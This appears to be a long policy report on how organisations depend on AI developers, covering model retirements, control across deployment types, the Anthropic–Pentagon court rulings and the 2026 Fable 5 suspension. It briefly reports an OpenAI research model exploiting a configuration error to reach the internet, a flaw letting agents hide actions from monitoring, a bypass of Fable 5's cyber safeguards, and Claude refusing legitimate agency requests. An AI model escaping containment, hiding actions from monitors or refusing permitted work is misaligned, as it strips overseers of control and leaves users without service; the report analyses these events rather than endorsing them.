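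Other differences show up only in use. Fortune (2026) reported that devoted users of GPT-4o found GPT-5.2 colder, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails to detect possible health concerns and discourage emotional attachment. These users were upset about losing the older model, so their impressions don't measure how much the behaviour changed, but they show that a change one group of users needs can spoil the product for another.

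An operator also can't tell from measured gains in ability whether a developer's next version will sort the company's alarms in the same way as the last one. The simulated cyber attacks run by the UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, show that newer models can do more, but they don't measure this kind of consistency.

OpenAI recommends that customers run representative requests through the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. It was also closing its own tool for such tests on 30 November 2026 and sending users to another product. A customer that had kept its tests in OpenAI's tool therefore had to move them as well as switch its assistant to the new model.

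A new version of a model can score higher on a test overall and still fail on cases the old version got right. Suppose the grid company has records of 1,000 past incidents with known causes, and the old version correctly identifies the cause in 950 of them while the new one does so in 960. The new version may still fail on as many as 40 incidents that the old one got right. The staff have learned where the old version goes wrong, but they don't yet know where the new one does.

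Rare mistakes are even harder to detect. If the new version makes a dangerous error once in every 1,000 incidents, and the incidents are independent, a test of 1,000 incidents has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of showing no such error. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 incidents without a dangerous error. Few mid-sized grid companies are likely to have that many well-documented faults, so most would have to simulate some. They would have about 60 days to do so, unless they had prepared the test before the notice arrived.

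### Who holds the levers in five forms of deployment

A developer that hosts the model controls all changes to it and can withdraw it. The operator can log questions and answers, switch the assistant off, and move to a competing developer. Any other control the operator has depends on its contract with the developer.

If a general cloud company hosts the model, some of the developer's control over it passes to that company, and which parts pass depends on the particular service the customer uses. Anthropic operates Claude on its own API, on one service within Amazon's cloud, on one within Google's, and on Microsoft Foundry. Amazon operates Claude on a different service, Bedrock, and Google manages its own version. Amazon and Google set the retirement dates for the versions they operate. Two grid companies that both use Claude on Google Cloud could therefore lose the same model on different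 days.

GPT-4o had different end dates on different services. It left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a tracker run by Change Radar, reports that Microsoft's cloud set 31 March for its standard deployments and 1 October for other types, while OpenAI's own API keeps dated versions until January 2027. Microsoft also scheduled automatic upgrades of the standard deployments from 9 March, three weeks before their retirement date. A customer that had planned its tests for the end of March could have been switched to a different model earlier in the month.

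Cloud hosts can also give less notice than developers. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, notifies customers 14 days before it retires a model, though for Anthropic and OpenAI models it may adjust that period to match the developer's schedule. A host can protect a customer from some of the developer's decisions, but it is also another company that can withdraw the model.

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service designed to limit foreign access or control. Chavez describes several versions. EU residents operate Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which Amazon governs separately from its other regions. Microsoft promises that Europeans will oversee operations and that customers will hold the encryption keys. It also keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if Microsoft is forced to stop service. Google's options range from software controls on its ordinary infrastructure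 to a cloud with no outside connection.

In the middle of that range, local staff run the machines and can see some of what happens on them. They may be able to delay an update or refuse to carry out a suspension if the provider has given them the technical means, but the developer still decides which versions to supply. The Swiss copy may not include any model's weights, since Chavez mentions Microsoft's code but not weights. A partner with the code but not the weights could keep the cloud running, but not the model that the grid company rents.

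A developer loses most of its control over a model deployed in isolation, because it has no connection to the model. Axios' *Anthropic* reported that Anthropic, in its dispute with the Pentagon, told a US appeals court that it had no visibility into its deployed models and no kill switch for them. The developer can still withhold the next version, end technical support or let the licence lapse. An operator should also ask whether the software contains a licence check with an expiry date, because that could shut the model down later even without a connection.

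If an operator runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer can't withdraw existing copies. It can only publish later versions on stricter terms or stop publishing them. If the operator rents the hardware and has a cloud company serve the open model, the cloud company can change or withdraw the service and set the date when the model is retired.

The table shows what an operator and its government can do in each case, leaving aside anything a special contract adds.

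| Ability | Developer hosts | Cloud company hosts | Sovereign cloud | Isolated deployment | Open weights on own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Questions and answers | Questions and answers | Also what local staff can see of the machines | Everything on the machines, though the supplier may have sealed the weights | Everything, including the weights |
| Stop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for its own copies |
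| Continue against the developer's will | No | Only while the host can and will serve it | For a time, if the weights are there and local staff can run them | Yes, unless the software has a built-in expiry | Yes, while the hardware lasts |
| Freeze or restore | Until the developer's retirement date | Until the host's retirement date | While local staff control updates | Yes | Yes |
| Replace | By connecting to another supplier | Often with another model from the same host | With models available in that cloud | With a model that someone brings in and installs | With any open model the hardware can run |

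The bottom row covers only obtaining another model. In every column, someone still has to test that model on the company's alarms, so the row looks more encouraging than it should.

### The day the tested version disappears

Suppose the grid company tested its assistant on Claude Sonnet 4.5, pinned that version and used it through Anthropic's own API. Anthropic notified customers on 30 September 2026. It emails customers with active deployments on its API, but the email may go to the software integrator if the integrator opened the account. The control room would then find out only when the integrator passed the message on, and some of the 61 days may have gone by then. If the integrator had used a cloud platform instead, Anthropic would have advised it to look up the date and not rely on an email.

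On 30 November every request returns the code 404, meaning that the requested item does not exist. A well-built assistant displays a clear message and the raw alarms, but a badly built one may leave its panel empty, which a tired operator could take to mean that nothing important has happened. The power stays on in either case. The loss is a nuisance on a quiet day, but during a storm staff have to find the cause of each fault without the alarm grouping they have come to expect.

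The quick repair is to change one line so that the assistant requests Claude Sonnet 5.5, the replacement Anthropic recommends. If the integrator had set a low temperature, these requests also fail, with a different error code, until somebody deletes the setting. The assistant then works again, but nobody has tested the new version on this grid. Because the tool only gives advice, going without it for a few days is probably safer than using it untested, as long as staff can still sort the alarms by hand.

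On Bedrock, Amazon's date would have applied instead of Anthropic's. In a sovereign cloud, the result would have depended on whether local staff held the weights and the right to keep serving them. A company with an isolated copy or an open-weight model on its own server would have seen no change.

The grid company's government could do little on the day itself, because it has no quick way to make a foreign developer bring back a retired version. A year earlier, it could have ordered the company to keep a second, tested model in reserve, without needing anyone's cooperation abroad.

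### What it costs to stay on an old version

An assistant that runs on an isolated, unchanging copy of a model does not automatically receive the developer's repairs. If a researcher finds wording that makes the model ignore its rules, a developer that hosts the model can add a filter for every customer at once. A company with an isolated copy has to learn of the problem, build or obtain its own filter, and install it. Until then, its assistant has a weakness that attackers can read about.

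The software around the model also needs repairs over time. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by popular web software such as Node.js and Envoy. The flaw could let an attacker run code on other people's machines. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's programmers had corrected the underlying error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. A company that froze its whole system that summer would have kept any copy of the flaw it contained. Isolating the network makes the flaw harder to reach, but someone then has to carry the repair in by hand.

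When OpenAI retires a model, it also retires, on the same date, the fine-tuned versions that customers have trained further on their own data. A grid company that had trained a model on its own names for substations and switches would have to repeat that work elsewhere. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning, and existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

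How much this matters depends on the task. For alarm sorting, operators might lose little by freezing a model for two or three years if someone maintains the surrounding software. Cyber defence operators need models close to the frontier, so an old model becomes less useful to them even if it still works.

### Withdrawals that developers chose

A developer can decide to withdraw its models when an integrator changes owners. In August 2026 SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular programming tool that offers models from several developers. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. On 28 August it gave notice that it would end Cursor's access, proposed 12 November as the shutoff date and said that it would supply no future models in the meantime. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not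 be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because other companies of Elon Musk's had violated contracts with it. It added that it was accountable for how customers used its coming model, Astra.

The programmers who used Cursor had done nothing to cause this. OpenAI acknowledged that they would be the most affected, and said it had given them the longest notice the contract provided, which was 76 days. The same could happen to the grid company if a rival of the developer bought its integrator, and its agreement with the integrator might not mention that possibility.

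Cursor's users had alternatives. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) noted that they could keep using supported OpenAI models through their own accounts. Within hours of the announcement, a co-founder of Anthropic said that his company would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to a report carried by Euronext. Switching models is easier in a tool that already offers several, and competitors were eager for the business.

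In the end OpenAI did not cut Cursor off. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new deadline, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that lets the tool, by then called Grok Build, keep OpenAI's models and gives it the GPT-6 family, including Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* mentions stronger protections on how customers use the models and their outputs, but Clubic found almost no detail about them. OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic relays TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public.

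Commercial pressure probably protected customers in this case, but nobody outside the two companies could count on that in September. A careful business customer would have spent those 76 days moving to another model and then learned that the move was unnecessary. A mid-sized country's grid company would also have less bargaining power than Cursor, because it is worth much less to a developer.

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 affected mainly OpenAI itself. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models while it strengthened its defences. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again. The pause also covered some inference, since OpenAI restarted training and "internal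 inference" of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The word "internal" suggests that customers kept their service throughout, though the statement quoted in The Tribune is not explicit about this. OpenAI was more explicit when it announced an earlier pause in August, saying that work on customer-facing products was continuing, as Fortune (2026) reported. A pause in training makes customers wait longer for the next version and for any repair that requires new weights. But if a model already on sale had a serious fault, the developer might have to stop providing the version its customers were using.

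### Why developers want to keep these levers

Developers rightly say they need to be able to stop misuse and repair faults. A group that uses a hosted model to write convincing scam messages loses access when the developer closes its account, but nobody can cut off the group's access if it runs an open-weight model. Developers also need to act quickly against misuse, because giving a hacker 60 days' notice would allow the misuse to continue during that time.

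Repairs also reach more people through a hosted service. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI systems for safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. Customers did not have to install anything, but they had no way to check the repairs, which METR and Redwood said they had not verified either.

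A developer can fix a problem with a model by retiring it. Critics of GPT-4o had said it was so agreeable that it came close to flattering users. VentureBeat relays the view that the campaign to save the model was a symptom of this problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its removal. If that is right, a promise to keep every version available for as long as customers want it would protect some of the worst versions.

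Some customers want developers to have more of these powers. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Monique Bhargava says that companies already ask vendors for kill-switch terms in their contracts because they worry about an AI system running out of control inside software they don't host and can't shut off themselves. The bill in the title, which two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Developers probably couldn't do this for open-weight models that others have already downloaded.

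The safety argument doesn't justify every change or withdrawal, however. Anthropic says that it retires models to free capacity for new ones. In an email to customers, reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI said its 2026 shutdowns would improve reliability and simplify model selection. These are sensible business reasons, since an old model occupies scarce chips and needs people to maintain it. But they aren't urgent, and a developer could give a hospital or a grid company two years' notice without making it harder to stop a criminal. The main obstacle is the cost, which a customer or its government could offer to pay.

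The conflict is sharper when a model used by thousands of innocent customers turns out to have a dangerous fault. The developer may judge that the model is unsafe for anyone to run, while a state whose hospitals depend on it may judge that keeping the flawed model is safer than suddenly losing it. Either could be right, depending on the fault and on what the hospitals could use instead. If the developer hosts the model, it can act on its own judgement at once, and the state has to persuade it to wait.

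## Did Anthropic still control Claude inside the Pentagon?

As far as anyone has shown, Anthropic could not switch off or change the copies of Claude that the US military was already running, and the government eventually stopped arguing that it could. Anthropic still influenced how those copies behaved because it had trained them, and it decided whether to offer the military the next version and on what terms. In September 2026, an appeals court in Washington held that this was enough for the Pentagon to treat the company as a supply chain risk. A month earlier, a court in California had struck down a parallel decision the Pentagon had made under a different law.

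### From a $200 million agreement to two lawsuits

The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which sets out the uncontested facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By March 2026 Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

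Anthropic's terms of use for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for instance, but had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted these terms at first, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted a contract clause allowing "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every AI contract include one. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. The company said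 it had never tested Claude for either use.

The Pentagon may not have wanted either of these uses. Its spokesman said in February that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or for weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If both sides meant what they said, they were arguing mainly about who would decide borderline cases.

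On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel supply. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Hegseth then posted an order to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and barred any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

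Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the military's national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It challenged the designation under the 2018 Act in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, where companies can contest exclusions under that Act (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). It challenged the § 3252 designation and the two social media orders in the district court in California.

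The early rulings conflicted. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures before her, but said the Pentagon could still switch to another AI supplier (Lin, 2026). On 8 April the judges in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

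### What each side said about an off switch

The Pentagon based its case on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. The California court found no other analysis behind the designation. Anthropic responded with declarations from two executives, including Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector.

| What Michael feared | What Anthropic's executives declared | What the government said later |
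|---|---|---|
| Anthropic disables Claude or changes its behaviour in the middle of an operation | Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a deployed model, and cannot see what the military asks it | Offered no evidence against this and dropped the claim |
| Claude "drifts" as Anthropic introduces new data | A deployed model stays as it is, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it | Did not dispute this |
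| A new model contains hidden biases or back doors | The department and cloud companies test every new model before the department approves it | Kept this concern, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model |

The executives had an interest in saying this, but the military had access to the systems and could have produced any evidence it had of outside interference. Michael told the court that the department was auditing its Anthropic software for intrusions, and the government never claimed that the audit had found one. This makes the executives' account fairly convincing.

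By their account, there was no switch because Anthropic hands the model to the department or one of its main contractors and has no further part in running it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic also doesn't supervise the tests done before a new model is approved, in which testers give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people.

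The declarations covered only Anthropic's own access. The military used Claude through other companies' platforms, and whoever operates the machines can presumably stop what runs on them. The Pentagon may therefore still have depended on a cloud company, even though the deployment kept Anthropic out.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, was in a weaker position. In 2025 it was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result, but it needed the developer's help to do its work. A hospital in another country that rents Claude over the internet is in much the same position and would probably get less attention.

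### The California ruling

Lin decided the first case on 27 August. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as a law about covert acts. Anthropic had openly insisted on two contract terms, and she did not see how that could lead to secret sabotage.

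Lin reasoned that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip something harmful into an update. The government admitted that Claude was no worse than other models in this respect, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, largely because the company had criticised it publicly. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids.

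Lin also found that the government had given Anthropic no proper chance to respond beforehand. Given that chance, the company could easily have corrected Michael's misunderstanding of how the technology worked. The law also required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures, but Lin found only standard phrases saying that none were available. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

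Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump's order had violated the separation of powers. Lin permanently blocked the § 3252 designation but left the department free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means, as MeriTalk reported.

### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit decided the other case on 25 September, by two to one. Section 4713 defines a supply chain risk more broadly. According to a legal alert on Mondaq, it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must also mean something malicious because it comes at the end of such a list. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao disagreed.

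By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The alert on Mondaq gives a similar account, in which the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access afterwards.

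The argument about updates is weak if the facts in the California case are right, because Anthropic could only offer the Pentagon a new model, which the Pentagon would test and could reject. The argument about training is stronger. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. If Claude refuses to help in the middle of an operation, the commander has the same problem whether someone at Anthropic has just intervened or the refusal comes from training that ended months ago.

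The majority relied on two pieces of evidence, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. Lin had apparently considered the same episodes and thought little of them. The refusals came from the commercial model at the CDC. In the other, an Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude in conversation with a software vendor but did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

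The judges in Washington, however, asked an easier question, which was whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable. Where the law was ambiguous, they read it in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao had called the technology a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. A judge who starts from that view and defers to the military on danger will probably find the fear of interference reasonable, even without evidence that Anthropic had ever interfered.

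The majority also saw no connection between Anthropic's public advocacy and its exclusion. In their view, the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. They treated the government's failure to give the required advance notice as harmless.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe, she read the 2018 Act as requiring the same malicious intent as § 3252, so she would have found the designation unlawful. In May she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

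The two rulings can both stand, because the Washington majority distinguished Lin's reasoning instead of rejecting it. One designation is blocked and the other remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks such requests usually fail but this one has a better chance than most, given the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. The government had also appealed Lin's March order, but both sides asked to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

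### Three kinds of developer influence

"Control" and "manipulate" are both too imprecise to describe what Anthropic could still do. In a hypothetical operation, a military analyst asks Claude Gov to pick out the important names in a batch of intercepted messages, some from Americans abroad.

If Anthropic controlled the running copy of Claude, it could see the request and block it, or switch the model off. Michael feared that Anthropic had this control, but the evidence is against it.

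Anthropic also has influence through the behaviour it trained into Claude. Claude might refuse the analyst's request, or answer it badly, because the request resembles something its training discouraged. Nobody at Anthropic would know. The company could not direct the refusal at this operation, nor remove it from that copy of the model if the military complained. It made the relevant training choices months earlier, possibly without imagining such a case.

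This influence is mostly separate from the contract. The two exclusions were terms in a usage policy that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. If Amodei had signed the "all lawful uses" clause on 27 February, Claude would have behaved the same way the next day. The government's lawyers came close to admitting this when they argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to suit its "moral and policy judgments", whatever the contract allowed the Pentagon to do. Lin inferred that signing would not have prevented the designation.

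The same reasoning limits what a state gains by changing suppliers, because every developer trains behaviour into its models. A state can choose a model that refuses less, or pay for different training, but it still has to test the result, and tests will reveal refusals only in situations the testers think to try. The majority described a real risk, but excluding Anthropic reduces it only if the replacement is more dependable in the same tasks.

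Control over the next version would not affect the analyst that night, but it matters over months as the old model falls behind. Anthropic could refuse to sell the military a newer model or attach conditions to it, and the Pentagon could refuse to install it.

Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, showed that the government could manage without the Claude models it already had more easily than it could ignore a better one. In April 2026, while the government was defending the designation in court, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. News reports said that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use it, and that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. Axios described agency heads scrambling to work out how to use the model to protect their systems.

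### What the Pentagon could do for itself

The Pentagon could see what its staff asked Claude and what Claude answered, but Anthropic could not. Testing also gave the Pentagon some idea of how each model would behave. Beyond that, Rao's remark suggests it was guessing, as it would have been with any other company's model.

At least outside the military, agencies could easily stop using Claude. The federal personnel office blocked it as soon as Trump posted his order. By the end of the following week, Treasury staff had lost access and the Department of Homeland Security had ordered firewall blocks. The agencies were acting on an order that a court later found unlawful.

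The case is a weaker test of whether the Pentagon could have kept using Claude against Anthropic's will, because Anthropic was not trying to withdraw it. The Pentagon went on using its copies of the model after declaring it a risk. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei offered to keep supplying models at nominal cost, with support from the company's engineers, for as long as the transition took. Without that offer, the copies would presumably have kept working unless a cloud company had sided with Anthropic. Yet Trump had threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out, which suggests that the government wanted more than the copies it already had.

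A deployed model did not change until the department approved another, so freezing a version took no effort. The department was therefore much better protected against unwanted changes than customers of Anthropic's hosted service. To restore an older model, however, the department would need to have kept a copy and the right to use it.

The Pentagon was always legally free to replace Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Replacing Claude was harder for the companies that had built it into products for the government. Their trade associations told the California court that partnerships had been frozen and that members had to re-engineer their products.

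Most states could not get the same arrangement. The Pentagon is part of a producer state, and Anthropic built special models for national security customers like the Pentagon. A dependent state could ask for copies on the same terms, but the company would be under another government's jurisdiction.

### A veto or a punishment?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes a more careful version of this argument. It says that a supplier of critical technology puts operations at risk simply by being able to withdraw it, change it or set terms for its use, even if the supplier never intends sabotage. This is right as a general point about suppliers, and it applies to power companies as much as to armies.

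Michael's best evidence was a meeting on 4 December 2025. He declared that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the exclusions. If that is accurate, the Pentagon had good reason to object, since a commander can't wait for a company to answer a call. Amodei's position was that no private company should take part in operational decisions, and that the exclusions covered broad areas of use, not particular operations. But someone has to decide whether a particular operation falls within one of those areas, and a contract that requires a call for permission gives the company part of that decision.

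Still, Anthropic's veto was contractual and covered two uses of one product. Anthropic could not have known from its own systems that the military had broken the terms, and could not have stopped the model if it had found out some other way. It could have sued or refused to sell the next version. The Pentagon could have done the work with people or another model. The restriction mattered more while Claude was the only frontier model on classified systems, but that resulted from the Pentagon's own purchasing, which the Pentagon could change.

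The main evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic is how far it went. Trump's ban covered agencies with no role in national security, and Hegseth's order to contractors covered business unrelated to the military. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He is unlikely to have written that if he thought Anthropic was a saboteur.

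The government replied that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish Anthropic for speaking out. Lin thought instead that the government had punished Anthropic publicly and was then willing to make a deal quietly. The D.C. Circuit found no retaliation, but that does not settle the disagreement, because its finding concerned only the § 4713 designation and not the two social media orders.

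The two readings explain different government actions. The Pentagon had an ordinary commercial reason to drop a supplier that refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, and Lin agreed that it could do so. The wider bans look like punishment because they did not address the risk Michael described. The § 4713 designation is harder to classify. The government said it needed more than ordinary purchasing rules to keep Anthropic out of its subcontractors' work, but Lin, considering the parallel designation, thought the ordinary rules probably covered subcontractors already.

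The majority's broad reading could affect other suppliers too. An article in the National Law Review notes that the government may now be able to use the 2018 Act against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its aims. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company would count as a supply chain risk if it warned that it would cut off service over unpaid bills. A developer that reads the ruling this way might drop its restrictions or refuse to sell to the military, which would leave the Pentagon with fewer models to choose from.

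## What did the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show?

In June 2026 the US government cut off all customers' access to two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in a single evening by sending a letter to their developer, Anthropic. The letter's legal basis was doubtful, but no court ruled on it before the government lifted the order 18 days later. The direct damage to infrastructure was probably small, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept running.

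### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small number of cyber defenders in Project Glasswing.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also hosts Claude, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the finding to federal officials, including the Treasury Secretary (Gizmodo, *Feds’ legal basis for ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models*). What happened next is disputed. On the government's side, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic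 refused (relayed in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, telling it to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring "the Mythos or Fable models" to any foreign person anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the wording, which Bloomberg had obtained. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, and the term also covers foreign companies. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

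Anthropic reportedly had about 90 minutes to comply. Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order* attributes that figure to the company, though neither of Anthropic's two public statements includes it. The letter arrived at 11:21 on a Friday night, Paris time, and the reported deadline fell just before 1 a.m.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign addresses would not have been enough, because an American hospital may employ a Canadian doctor and Anthropic has no record of the citizenship of a customer's staff. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that such a control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

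### How dangerous was the bypass?

Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting sales of a consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied on the evening of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that no developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

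Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, and the government's later explanations added little. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards used before the order and those used after it, and found both extraordinarily strong.

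Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but outsiders could check its claim about other models. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading for the same reason. In later tests, Anthropic found that even weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If that is right, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners did little to keep this ability from them. The government may have had a better case that it did not publish. On 18 June, four members of the House asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and the criteria he would use to end the order (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

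Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model. It wanted any such decision to be made under a statute, through a fair process grounded in technical facts.

### The models come back in stages

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use the model. The list covered more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained suspended.

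Accounts differ on when Fable 5 returned. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) gives 30 June. According to Anthropic's announcement, the government lifted the controls that day, but customers got the model back on 1 July. Those who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore it there, which it promised to do "as quickly as possible".

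Fable 5 behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had worked closely with the government to train a new filter, which blocked the reported bypass in over 99% of cases. The filter also stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary coding work and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A customer who had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would have had to test it again. The government had strongly influenced how Anthropic used its authority to update the model, and the result applied to customers in every country.

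Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners in the same week, reportedly at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with voluntary reviews. The government may not need to send many more such letters if developers expect it to use them.

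### Is answering a foreigner's question an export?

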